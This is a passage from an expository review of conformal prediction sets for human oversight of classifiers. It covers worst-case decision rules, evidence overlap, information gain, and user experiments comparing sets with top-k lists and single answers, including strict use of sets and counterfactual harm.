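Other strategies depend on the labels outside the set, so an example needs at least three possible labels. Suppose an ecologist believes that half the wild canines photographed in a district are coyotes, a third are dogs and a sixth are wolves. Software whose prediction sets have 95% coverage returns "dog, wolf" for a photograph. If the ecologist uses the set to verify an earlier guess, they might divide 95% of the probability between dog and wolf in proportion to their earlier beliefs. Dog then gets 0.63, wolf 0.32 and coyote 0.05, so the ecologist picks dog.

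But past records might show that when the software returned exactly this set, the animal was a wolf 70% of the time. The verifying ecologist would then usually be wrong. One mistake is to apply the 95% to a single set. Another is to assume that the software sorts animals into fixed, non-overlapping groups and reports the right one. Real sets overlap, so a set that includes wolf but not coyote may be strong evidence for a wolf.

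A person might also extend the set to similar labels. Since a coyote looks like both a dog and a wolf, the ecologist could treat it as included too. The set would then contain all three animals, and the ecologist would return to the original beliefs, with coyote the most likely. This ignores the set's exclusion of coyote, the only label it had ruled out, though extending the set could help when the true animal is one the system has no label for, such as a fox.

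A more promising use of a prediction set is to save attention. An ecologist who has time to compare the photograph with only two reference pictures can spend that time on dogs and wolves. Hullman and colleagues connect this to rational inattention, a theory in economics in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. The saving grows with the number of possible labels, and it doesn't matter much that the set is unranked, because the overseer ranks the candidates by looking. This use requires the overseer's own reading of the picture to be good but incomplete, since someone who already knew exactly how pictures relate to animals would learn nothing from the set.

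### Preparing for the worst case

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give the main reply to this criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result, but argue that sets suit risk-averse people, who want a limit on the loss in each case. These people want the limits to hold in at least a share 1 − α of all cases and to be as low as possible on average. In finance, this kind of limit is known as value at risk.

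For a person who knows only the set, the best rule is to find the highest cost that each action could have for any label in the set, then choose the action for which that cost is lowest. The proof, which assumes that α is below 0.5, has two steps:

1. The ceiling holds often enough. The set contains the true label in at least 1 − α of cases, and in those cases the cost can't be higher than the worst one in the set.
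2. No other rule can promise a lower ceiling. The coverage guarantee allows for a world in which every case produces this same set and the true label is always the member that is worst for the chosen action. Coverage in that world is 100%, yet the person pays the worst cost in the set every time. The best protection is therefore to choose the action whose worst cost is lowest.

For the set "faulty, sound", checking costs at most 1 and letting the part through costs up to 3, so the rule is to check, whether the chance of a fault is 0.2 or 0.4. Parts with the set "sound" go through unchecked. Over the whole batch this costs 224, more than deciding from probabilities (184) or checking nothing (204). But only 8 faulty parts get through, compared with 28 when deciding from probabilities and 68 when checking nothing.

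Such caution makes sense when savings on other cases can't make up for a bad result, such as when each case is a patient, or when an organisation has to keep failures below a fixed rate. This caution also depends on α. Someone who knows that the chance of a fault is 0.2, and accepts that the ceiling may fail a quarter of the time (α = 0.25), would let the part through, because the chance of this costing nothing is 0.8, which is above the required 0.75.

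Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but meant doing nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With α at 0.02, their cautious method reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. The loss in utility was larger in a test on film recommendations, where cutting bad recommendations by 75% lowered average utility by 15%.

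The X-ray result partly reflects the utilities that the researchers chose. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy person and 0 for a COVID-19 patient, while more tests scored 4 and 8 respectively. If these are the only two possible diagnoses, tests have the higher expected utility only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. A hospital that finds this unacceptable could give untreated COVID-19 a much lower score and keep maximising expected utility. In the factory, raising the cost of a missed fault from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold for checking a part to one sixth, so the overseer would check all the doubtful parts even without a worst-case rule. The worst-case rule still has a practical advantage because it needs only the order of the costs, and people may agree that a missed diagnosis is worse than an unnecessary test without agreeing on how much worse.

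### Limits of the worst-case argument

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a risk-averse person loses nothing by receiving a set instead of the full probabilities, but this holds only for sets designed around the decision. Such a set can be built from the best possible action and ceiling for each case by including every label for which that action stays within the ceiling. The ceiling holds as often as required, so the set has the required coverage, and applying the worst-case rule to the set gives a ceiling at least as good.

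An ordinary list of labels above a cut-off doesn't have this property. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that any set with the required coverage gives a valid guarantee, but only an optimised set gives the strongest one. An optimised set is close to a recommendation, because the designer must already know the possible actions and how to weigh their consequences. An overseer who weighs those consequences differently would need a different set.

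Large sets also cause problems for the worst-case rule. If every set contained every label, the rule would choose the same action every time. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports that sets were often large in tasks such as tutoring, where the right teaching strategy was very uncertain, and that this could make worst-case choices perform badly.

The rule also ignores labels outside the set. Suppose the parts are for aircraft and a missed fault costs 500. When the set contains only "sound", the rule is still to let the part through, because that isn't costly if the part is sound. But about one such part in a hundred is faulty, so letting these parts through costs an average of 5 each, while a check costs 1.

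Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this by limiting the expected cost instead. If the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, the highest possible expected cost of an action is

worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. At most a share α of the probability can lie outside the set, and the formula puts all of it on the worst label there. With α = 0.01 and the set "sound", letting a part through has a bound of 0.03 when a missed fault costs 3 and 5 when it costs 500. The overseer should let the ordinary part through and check the aircraft part. The derivation assumes that coverage holds for each individual input, which no method can usefully guarantee without further assumptions. In practice Wang and Dobriban use sets with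 marginal coverage, and in their experiments these still reduced critical mistakes.

### When the overseer knows something the model doesn't

Organisations often keep a person in charge because that person may notice things the software can't. Suppose a part rattles when the inspector picks it up. If 60% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones rattle, regardless of how they look in photographs, a rattle triples the odds of a fault. For a part with a 0.2 probability of a fault, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43, so the inspector should now check it.

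Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on photographs alone is no longer the right one for someone who has heard the rattle. It is still a good starting point, because the inspector can update it. A set gives a starting point only to an inspector with records, who can take the 30% figure for doubtful parts and, by tripling the odds, raise the chance to 0.56 after hearing the rattle. The coverage figure also changes, because among rattling parts the set "sound" is wrong almost 3% of the time instead of 1%.

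A person should not, however, count evidence that the software has already used. Suppose the inspector notices a dark line in the photograph, and such lines are also three times as common on faulty parts. If the software took the line into account in arriving at 0.2, the chance of a fault is still 0.2. An inspector who triples the odds again gets 0.43 and checks the part unnecessarily. People using the verifying strategy can make the same mistake. An ecologist who thinks "coyote" because of the shape of the muzzle, then finds coyote on the list, may count this as independent confirmation even though both judgements come from the same few pixels.

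*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether a person's evidence and an AI system's evidence are independent. In its example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI system merely repeated the doctor's evidence, the chance would still be 6.5% after both flags.

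Their theory describes a person who always treats the AI system's advice as independent. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. The person and the system both estimate a number, and the precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the starting knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI system's evidence have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, and T is their sum, the average squared error with advice is

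1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Without advice, the error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). When λ is below one half, advice always helps. Above that, it helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), so weak advice increases the person's error.

For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1 and λ be 0.75. Advice with a precision of 0.5 raises the error from 0.50 to 0.52. Advice helps only when its precision is above 1, and then the AI system does better alone than the person does with its help. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse for seeing the advice. The formula applies to numerical estimates and an idealised reader, so we can't use it to predict how much harm double counting does with prediction sets. It suggests that a designer should find out what evidence the overseer and the model share.

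### Does a shorter set mean more information?

A set that shrinks from six labels to two seems to contain more information. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical basis for averages over many cases. It scores a set by adding the number of labels to a penalty of 1/λ if the set misses the true label, where λ is a cut-off between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the overlap above). Including a label with probability p adds 1 to the score and reduces the expected penalty by p/λ, so the set with the lowest expected score includes every label with a probability of at least λ. Simple conformal sets have the same form.

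The lowest achievable average score measures uncertainty, and the amount by which new data lower it measures the information gained. The researchers prove that the reduction in average set size lies between two values of this information gain, one calculated at the cut-off before the new data and the other at the cut-off after, apart from error terms for an imperfect model and a limited calibration set. Averaging the information gain over all values of λ gives exactly Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The researchers also show that a degraded version of the data, such as a blurred photograph, can't shrink the sets more on average than the original does, again apart from error terms.

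This justifies using average set size, at a fixed coverage, to compare sources of information such as two cameras. In one experiment, Zhang and Bates added features of photographs one at a time. On a collection with 100 categories, the sets averaged 12.7 labels when features were chosen by set size and 13.8 when they were chosen by Shannon information. But smaller sets didn't always come with more accurate top labels. On artificial data with 40 labels, choosing by set size gave an average of 2.2 labels and a correct top label 75.0% of the time, while choosing by accuracy gave 3.6 labels and 76.8%.

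The theorem doesn't imply that the length of a single set measures how much the overseer has learned about that case. For example, if a second photograph casts doubt on a confident prediction of "lynx", the set gets longer even though the ecologist now knows more.

A shorter set doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. In the factory, a 99% target without any photographs would require both labels for every part. The photographs reduced the average to 1.2 labels, but with a missed fault costing 3, the overseer saved nothing by using these shorter sets. Splitting the doubtful parts into those at 0.2 and those at 0.4 left every set at two labels and saved 20.

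### Showing probabilities beside the set

A display could include both the set and the probabilities, for example "faulty 0.4, sound 0.6". This would restore the ranking and let overseers who weigh the possible errors differently make different choices. If the probabilities were perfect, the set would add no information, though it could still save reading time. When they are imperfect, the set has a coverage guarantee that the probabilities lack.

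Full calibration is very hard to achieve with many labels, because every combination of probabilities the model gives has to match the actual frequencies. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough to justify acting on the forecasts as if they were correct. It requires the average forecast to match the actual frequencies among the cases that lead to each action. Suppose the software gives half the parts in the last group a fault probability of 0.35 and the other half 0.45, when the true figure is 0.40 for both. Both forecasts are wrong, but all these parts still get a check, and the average forecast for them is the correct 0.40.

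Acting on such forecasts is the best policy in the worst-case sense that no other policy guarantees a higher expected utility across all the situations consistent with the calibration. When the guarantee is weaker than decision calibration, the best policy can be more cautious. Decision calibration also depends on the overseer's costs. If a missed fault cost 2.6, checking would be worthwhile only when the probability of a fault was above 0.385, and the overseer would wrongly let through the parts marked 0.35. One forecast can be decision-calibrated for several overseers, but the developer has to know their costs.

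A simpler addition is the past record for the set on the screen, such as "30% of parts with this result were faulty". This is easy with two labels because there are only three possible non-empty sets. With six animals there are 63, and many would occur too rarely to give a reliable figure. With hundreds of species, a developer would have to group similar sets, and the record would then describe the group rather than the specific set the overseer sees.

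## Do people choose more accurately when shown a prediction set?

In most tests so far, people shown a prediction set have chosen more accurately than people given no help. It is less clear whether a set helps more than a simpler display, such as a single answer. The evidence comes mainly from three online experiments with members of the public. These experiments compared sets against different alternatives and used sets of very different lengths.

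### Sets compared with a list of three

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people for their main trial and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each person did one of three tasks. The first was to choose which of 20 labels matched an everyday object, photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. The second was to choose which of 10 emotions a Reddit comment expressed. The third was to read a sentence from Wikipedia and choose which of 20 categories, such as company or politician, a highlighted name belonged to.

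For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top-3 list and 50 saw a conformal set built with RAPS. Neither display showed the model's scores or ranking. The researchers measured how often the top-3 list missed the right label on the calibration data and used that rate as α for the sets, so that both displays should contain the right answer about equally often. On the emotion task, for example, the list missed 8.5% of the time, so α was 0.085. The table shows how the two displays performed on the test data.

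| Task | Average set size | Coverage: top-3 list | Coverage: set | Model's top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 91.1% |

People with sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks. The difference in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants, was 0.5 for objects, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for names. On emotions, people got 59.1% right with sets and 55.4% with lists, or about two more right answers out of 50, even though the sets contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists did. Compared with no help, sets improved accuracy by a d of 0.8 to 1.0. People with top-3 lists were also more accurate than people with no help on emotions and names, but their advantage on objects was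 not statistically clear.

The sets didn't consistently save time. On the names task, people with sets were much faster than both other groups. On the other two tasks, no difference in time was statistically clear, and people with no help were fastest at judging emotions. A shortlist leaves fewer options to consider, but people also have to read it.

Some features of the trial probably made the sets easier to use than they would be at work. Participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how much to trust the display, whereas many overseers never find out whether they were right. Participants were also shown the statement "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels listed. This is the same misreading of coverage that Hullman and colleagues found in research articles.

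No group in the trial saw only a single answer from the model, which matters because the model did well alone. On objects, people were more accurate than the model even without help, and sets improved their accuracy further. This is called complementarity, when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. On emotions and names, however, the model's top answer was right more often than people with sets were, by 8 points for emotions. Participants couldn't copy the model's top answer, because the display identified it only when the set had one label. The comparison is also a little unfair to people on the emotions task, because the "right" answer is the judgement of earlier human annotators, and the model had trained on thousands of their judgements.

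The model's accuracy varied more across kinds of object than people's did. People shown prediction sets tended to do worse than unaided people on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets. They sometimes did better than both the model and unaided people on objects it recognised well, such as sandals and candles.

### Do sets help by being shorter or by signalling doubt?

The conformal sets had fewer names than the top-3 lists, and their length showed how uncertain the model was. Cresswell and colleagues credit both features, but their main trial can't separate their effects. For the sharp daylight photograph of a lynx, an unranked top-3 list might read "bobcat, cat, lynx", while the conformal set reads "lynx". An ecologist who does better with the set may benefit because it leaves out two wrong names, or because a set with one name shows the system is confident.

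The benefit was largest when the set had only one label. A one-label set shows the model's best guess, which the unranked top-3 list mixes in with two other labels. Part of the advantage may therefore come just from telling people the model's top answer, which a single-answer display would also do.

In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues rebuilt the emotion sets from the same model with a different temperature, which raised the average size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Fifty new people scored 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the first group. They were about as accurate as the first group on sets of any given size, but the new procedure produced fewer sets with only one label. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from short sets, but the evidence is weak because the drop of 2.2 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8, and the follow-up was not part of the registered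 plan.

Another follow-up tested 100 new people on the objects task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time. People shown prediction sets were much more accurate with the stronger model than with the weaker one. People shown top-3 lists improved less, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both displays. A better model produces more sets with only one label, while a top-3 list always has three.

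Long sets also tend to go with hard cases. People who had no help, and so never saw the sets, were still slower and less accurate on cases where the model produced long sets. So if people make more mistakes when shown long sets, the length may not be the cause.

The main evidence that people respond to the signal is the adoption rate, the share of answers that participants chose from the display:

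| Task | Coverage shown to participants | Adoption: top-3 list | Adoption: set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People with sets followed them about as often as the stated coverage would justify, while people with lists followed theirs slightly more often. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length of a set may better show people when to trust it. But the differences are at most two percentage points, and a list of three is more likely than a set of one or two to include the answer the person would have chosen anyway. People could also follow 92% of the sets and still be wrong about which 8% to reject.

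A cleaner test, which none of the three experiments ran, would show everyone the same three names and tell only half the participants whether the model was confident. Any improvement in that half would then come from the confidence information alone.

### Sets compared with a single answer

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared sets with single answers before proposing a rule for leaving some cases entirely to a person. Thirty people saw the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Half saw the model's top answer with each photograph, and half saw a RAPS set with an α of 0.10. Both groups were right 76% of the time.

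The researchers picked the photographs by hand, and their choice should have favoured the sets. For a third of the photographs, the single answer was wrong but the set contained the right one. They seem to have picked no photographs for which the set left out the right answer, although sets with 90% coverage normally do so about one time in ten. Still, the tie doesn't prove that sets are no better. With 15 people in each group, each average had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

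Participants did prefer the sets. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the sets' usefulness at 6.9 and the single answers' at 5.4, and they rated their trust in the model at 8.0 with sets and 5.9 with single answers. On the third of the photographs that were hardest for the model, the usefulness ratings were 7.3 and 5.3, but on the easiest third they didn't clearly differ. People with sets were more confident in their own answers on those easy photographs (8.8 against 7.9) but no more accurate. An organisation that wants overseers to question a system's mistakes shouldn't count extra trust or confidence as a benefit unless accuracy also improves.

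In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment that also included a single-answer group. They recruited 600 people to label ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 labels to choose from. A quarter of them had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its score, its ten highest-scoring answers with their scores, or a RAPS set with a 95% target, which listed labels in the model's order but without scores. Participants could also search the full tree of labels for an answer that wasn't displayed, and they earned $0.25 for each correct label.

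Each person labelled 16 photographs. Four were ordinary, and the researchers had heavily corrupted the other twelve by blurring them or adding artificial snow or frost. The model had not been trained or calibrated on corrupted images like these. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Photographs | No help | Model alone | Person with single answer | Person with top-10 list | Person with set |
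|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 52% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

On ordinary photographs, all three displays made people much more accurate, but the set helped no more than the single answer, and people shown sets were only as accurate as the model. On corrupted photographs, people shown any of the displays were more accurate than either people or the model alone, and those shown sets did best, by 4 points.

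### Sets of ninety labels

These averages combine very different photographs, which Zhang and colleagues had sorted by how hard they were for the model and by the length of their prediction sets. For each display, the table below gives how often it contained the right label, followed by how often the people using it were correct.

| Photographs | Average set size | Single answer | Top-10 list | Set |
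|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 40% / 55.6% | 100% / 64.5% | 90% / 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 100% / 89.6% | 100% / 85.7% | 100% / 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0% / 16.9% | 60% / 36.3% | 90% / 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 10% / 40.9% | 20% / 30.1% | 90% / 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted photographs, every display contained the right label, so extra labels could only distract, and people did best with the single answer. On hard ordinary photographs, people did best with sets averaging eight labels, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. With sets averaging about 51 labels, they were right only 52.8% of the time on these photographs.

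For the hard corrupted photographs with shorter sets, the AI's single answer was always wrong. People who saw that answer did worse than people with no help, who were right 23.6% of the time. People who saw prediction sets were right nearly twice as often as people with no help.

In the last row, people with sets were right about as often as people with no help, who were right 52.2% of the time on these photographs. Sets of 91 labels therefore neither improved nor reduced accuracy on average. People with the top-10 list were right far less often because the list misled them. It contained the right label for only two photographs out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for the sets.

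These sets were nine times as long as the top-10 lists, so their advantage can't have come from being short. They contained the right label much more often, and people may also have taken their length as a sign to be careful. Because the displays had different coverage, the experiment can't show how much each effect mattered.

When people with prediction sets mislabeled an ordinary photograph, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. For people with top-10 lists, the figure was 80%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long displays take more mental effort, so people may settle for a label that seems good enough.

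### How people used the displays

Participants in the same experiment could describe how they had reached their answers. About 39% of those shown prediction sets reported looking at the model's suggestions first and then judging them for themselves. Another 23% formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was among the suggestions. Hullman and colleagues discuss two similar strategies in theory, using a set to narrow the options and using it to verify a judgement. Only about 1% reported ignoring the sets completely.

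About 60% of participants shown a single answer used the tree of labels to find a better match, compared with 23 to 28% of those shown longer displays. On ordinary photographs, 90% of people shown sets and 95% of people shown top-10 lists never chose a label from outside the display. On corrupted photographs, these shares fell to 48% and 25%. The sets for corrupted photographs were long, so they were easier to stay within because they contained more of the labels a person might think of.

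Zhang and colleagues also counted the steps in the label tree between each answer and the truth. In the tree with six animals, answering "wolf" for a coyote is two steps off, up to canine and back down, while "lynx" is four steps off. For hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, answers were 1.5 steps off on average with sets, 1.8 with either of the other displays and 2.4 with no help. On these photographs, people shown a single answer were about as accurate as people with no help, but their answers were closer to the truth. A wrong suggestion can still lead people to the right part of the tree, which is useful if they only need a broad category.

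On hard corrupted photographs, people's answers were 3.4 steps from the truth when the sets were longer, compared with 4.2 when they were shorter. The researchers speculate that more labels may give people more clues. A simpler explanation is that the photographs with longer sets were easier for people, since without any help they were right twice as often on those photographs as on the ones with shorter sets.

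At the end, participants stated how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 photographs. On average, they offered $1.70 for single answers, $1.84 for top-10 lists and $1.78 for sets. Compared with no help, the displays had raised average earnings by only $0.86, $0.88 and $0.98, respectively. People overvalued all three displays, and they didn't value sets the most, even though average earnings were slightly higher with sets. The differences between displays are small enough to be noise, and participants had no way to know how they would have done without help.

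### Why the results seem to conflict

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on every task, but in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, sets had no advantage on ordinary photographs. One reason is the number of possible labels. The tasks in the Cresswell trial had 10 or 20 labels, so participants could see every possible answer at once, and an average set contained about two. The Zhang trial had 1,000 labels, too many for anyone to keep in mind, and the sets for ordinary photographs contained about 20 on average.

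Those sets were long partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the photographs. Of 25,000 ordinary photographs, 56% had sets with at most one label. But a set of one is nearly the same as a single answer, so they used equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, and of shorter and longer sets. Someone labelling an ordinary collection would see far more sets of one label, which would make the sets easier to use but less different from single answers.

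The experiments also treated the model's scores differently. Cresswell and colleagues left them out of both displays, so they compared sets with an unranked list that didn't show which label was most likely. Zhang and colleagues showed scores with the single answers and top-10 lists but not with the sets. On an easy photograph, people can see from a high score that they can accept the first label, but they can't see this from a set without scores. Neither experiment tested a set with scores beside the labels, although this would be simple to build.

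An overseer also cannot simply use single answers for easy photographs and sets for hard ones. Zhang and colleagues classified a photograph as easy if the model gave the true label a score of at least about 0.49. Nobody can apply this rule to a new photograph without knowing its true label.

The choice of corrupted photographs also favoured the sets. Across all the photographs with the same kinds of corruption, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time and the top-10 lists about 70%. Among the 40 that participants could see, the sets contained it 95% of the time and the lists 70%. The sets' 4-point lead might well have been smaller if they had missed the right label as often as they did in the full collection. The experiment also used only ten photographs per group, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between photographs within a group. The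 reported uncertainty ranges are therefore probably too narrow for predicting results on new photographs.

Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, concludes in the blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that the results are most relevant when someone chooses prediction sets because they expect coverage to hold up better than other displays when conditions change unexpectedly. She doubts people would have good intuitions about this in practice. The original paper adds that the benefits are relatively small, and that a developer might gain more by using the calibration photographs to train a better classifier.

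No one seems to have independently replicated any of these experiments. The closest study, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), is by some of the same researchers and tested 600 new people on three new tasks. Participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recordings of actors. The researchers compared each of three kinds of set with no help, separately for each group of people shown in the data. The odds of a correct answer were higher with sets in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and 13 of these improvements were statistically clear. This supports the finding that sets are better than no help, but the experiment didn't include single answers or lists of fixed length.

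## Should people be held to the options in the set?

In the experiments above, people could always give an answer that wasn't in the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring them to choose from the set. Ordinary advice helps only people who can tell when to trust it, and research on confidence scores and explanations hasn't found a dependable way to teach this skill. People who have to choose from the set don't need this skill, because the designer decides in advance how much they will rely on the model by setting how long the sets should be.

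### Tuning the sets to the person

A person held to the set can be right only when the set contains the true label, so

accuracy = P(set contains the true label) × P(person picks it, given that the set contains it).

Raising the error rate α shortens the sets. They then miss the true label more often, but when they contain it, the person has fewer wrong labels to confuse it with. Straitouri and colleagues choose the α that makes the product largest, whatever coverage results. With some invented figures, the best choice is 95% coverage:

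| Coverage | Person right when the set contains the true label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 92% | 87% |
| 88% | 97% | 85% |

The middle column has to come from somewhere. The 2022 paper estimates it from the person's record of mistakes when working alone. If C(y, y′) is the share of cases with true label y that the person labels y′, then the chance of picking y from a set S that contains it is

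C(y, y) / Σ C(y, y′), summed over the labels y′ in S.

Suppose an ecologist working alone calls 60% of wolves "wolf", 25% "coyote" and 10% "dog". The formula assumes that when a label is removed, its share is divided among the remaining labels in proportion to their own shares. For a photograph of a wolf, the ecologist's chance of being right is therefore 63% (60/95) with the set "coyote, wolf, dog" and 71% (60/85) with "coyote, wolf". In simulations based on real people's mistakes, Straitouri and colleagues found that such a system would cut a person's errors by about 80%, and that the person would make over 72% fewer errors than the classifier alone. But the simulated people followed the formula exactly, and real people may not.

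Tuning α in this way gives up the marginal coverage guarantee, but that matters less here than elsewhere because the aim is to help the person answer accurately rather than to achieve a stated coverage.

### Learning from real choices

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) replaces the earlier formula with a method that learns from what people actually choose. It relies on a weaker assumption, monotonicity, which has two versions. Under interventional monotonicity, people are on average at least as likely to pick the true label from a smaller set as from a larger one, provided both sets contain it. Counterfactual monotonicity applies to one person on one occasion, so anyone who correctly picks "wolf" from "coyote, wolf, dog" would also have picked it from "coyote, wolf".

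Researchers can test the first version by showing different sets to different people, but they can't test the second, because a person can see a given photograph for the first time only once. The assumption is plausible for short lists, though an extra name could sometimes help by reminding a person what to look for.

With m calibration examples there are only m possible cut-offs, and hence m systems to compare. The researchers treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others. Trying every cut-off in turn would be slow. Counterfactual monotonicity speeds up the search because one answer also shows what would have happened with many other cut-offs:

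1. Show a person the set from the middle cut-off, record the answer, then look up the true label.
2. If the answer is right, count it as right for every smaller set that contains the true label and wrong for every smaller set that doesn't.
3. If the answer is wrong although the set contained the true label, count every larger set as wrong too. If the set didn't contain it, count every smaller set as wrong.
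4. Repeat with a new photograph and the middle of the cut-offs that remain. When every cut-off has a result, start another round, and drop any cut-off that is clearly worse than another.

With 120 cut-offs, a round takes about seven answers instead of 120. However, someone has to find out the true label each time. To test how much the method depends on the assumption, the researchers scrambled people's answers so that the assumption failed across all the images. One version of the search still chose a cut-off with an accuracy only 3.8% below that of the best one.

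### Strict and lenient use

The same paper reports the main experiment on whether to restrict people to the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck, under heavy visual noise. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Under strict use, participants could choose only from the set. Under lenient use, the researchers encouraged them to choose from the set but also let them select "Other" to see the remaining labels. The researchers tested every set the classifier could produce for each photograph, a total of 19,200 photograph-set pairs.

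People were more accurate under strict use at every competitive value of α. The difference disappeared only when α was so high that many sets were empty, since both versions let people choose freely when a set is empty. The experiment also supported interventional monotonicity. Among sets that contained the true label, people were more accurate with smaller ones, except on easy photographs, where they were nearly always right.

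Letting people answer outside the set can help only when the set omits the right answer, which is rare with well-chosen sets. Suppose coverage is 95% and people who can answer outside the set get half of the missed cases right. They gain 2.5 right answers per 100 photographs. They lose more than they gain if the extra options turn right answers into wrong ones in more than 2.6% of the cases where the set was correct, and a little misplaced confidence is enough for that to happen.

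Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that, under lenient use, people gave a right answer despite a wrong set less often than they gave a wrong answer despite a correct set. This comparison is imprecise because the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from inside the set, which they could also do under strict use. The overall result is better evidence, because strict use never produces a right answer when a non-empty set is wrong. Lenient use could therefore do worse only by losing more right answers on correct sets than it gained on wrong ones. The obvious explanation is that people left correct sets more often than they left wrong ones for the right answer.

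The participants were members of the public, although the paper calls them experts. They did only one task, with images like those used for calibration. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that studies with professionals such as doctors are needed, and note that their own study cost £7,150 even without professionals.

### Making someone fail who would have succeeded

Restricting people to the options in the set can improve their average accuracy but make some decisions worse. An ecologist who recognises a wolf, but has to choose between "coyote" and "dog", will record the wrong animal. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez study this objection to their own design in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). They define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person who was right alone would have been wrong with the system.

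Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the rate of harm has to rest on an assumption. Suppose an ecologist working alone gets 760 of 1,000 photographs right, and the sets have 95% coverage:

| | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true animal | 740 | 210 |
| Set misses the true animal | 20 | 30 |

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, anyone who would have been right alone will also be right when given a set that contains the correct answer. The harm is then limited to exactly the 20 cases (2%) in which the ecologist knew the answer and the set left it out. A hospital could calculate this rate from decisions its doctors had made alone, before using the system with patients.

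Interventional monotonicity gives only a range for the harm. It implies that people with correct sets make no more mistakes on average than they would alone, which means at most 210 here. But those mistakes could all be on photographs the ecologist would otherwise have got right, so the harm is between 20 and 230 cases, or 2% and 23%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this range is often wide. Experiments can check this version of the assumption, but it gives a much less useful answer than the version they can't check.

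To keep harm below a chosen limit, the researchers use conformal risk control. Under the stronger assumption, they take the smallest sets for which

(number of harmed calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1)

is no higher than the limit. With 199 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, at most three cases may be harmed. The result holds on average over calibration sets, like the ordinary coverage guarantee.

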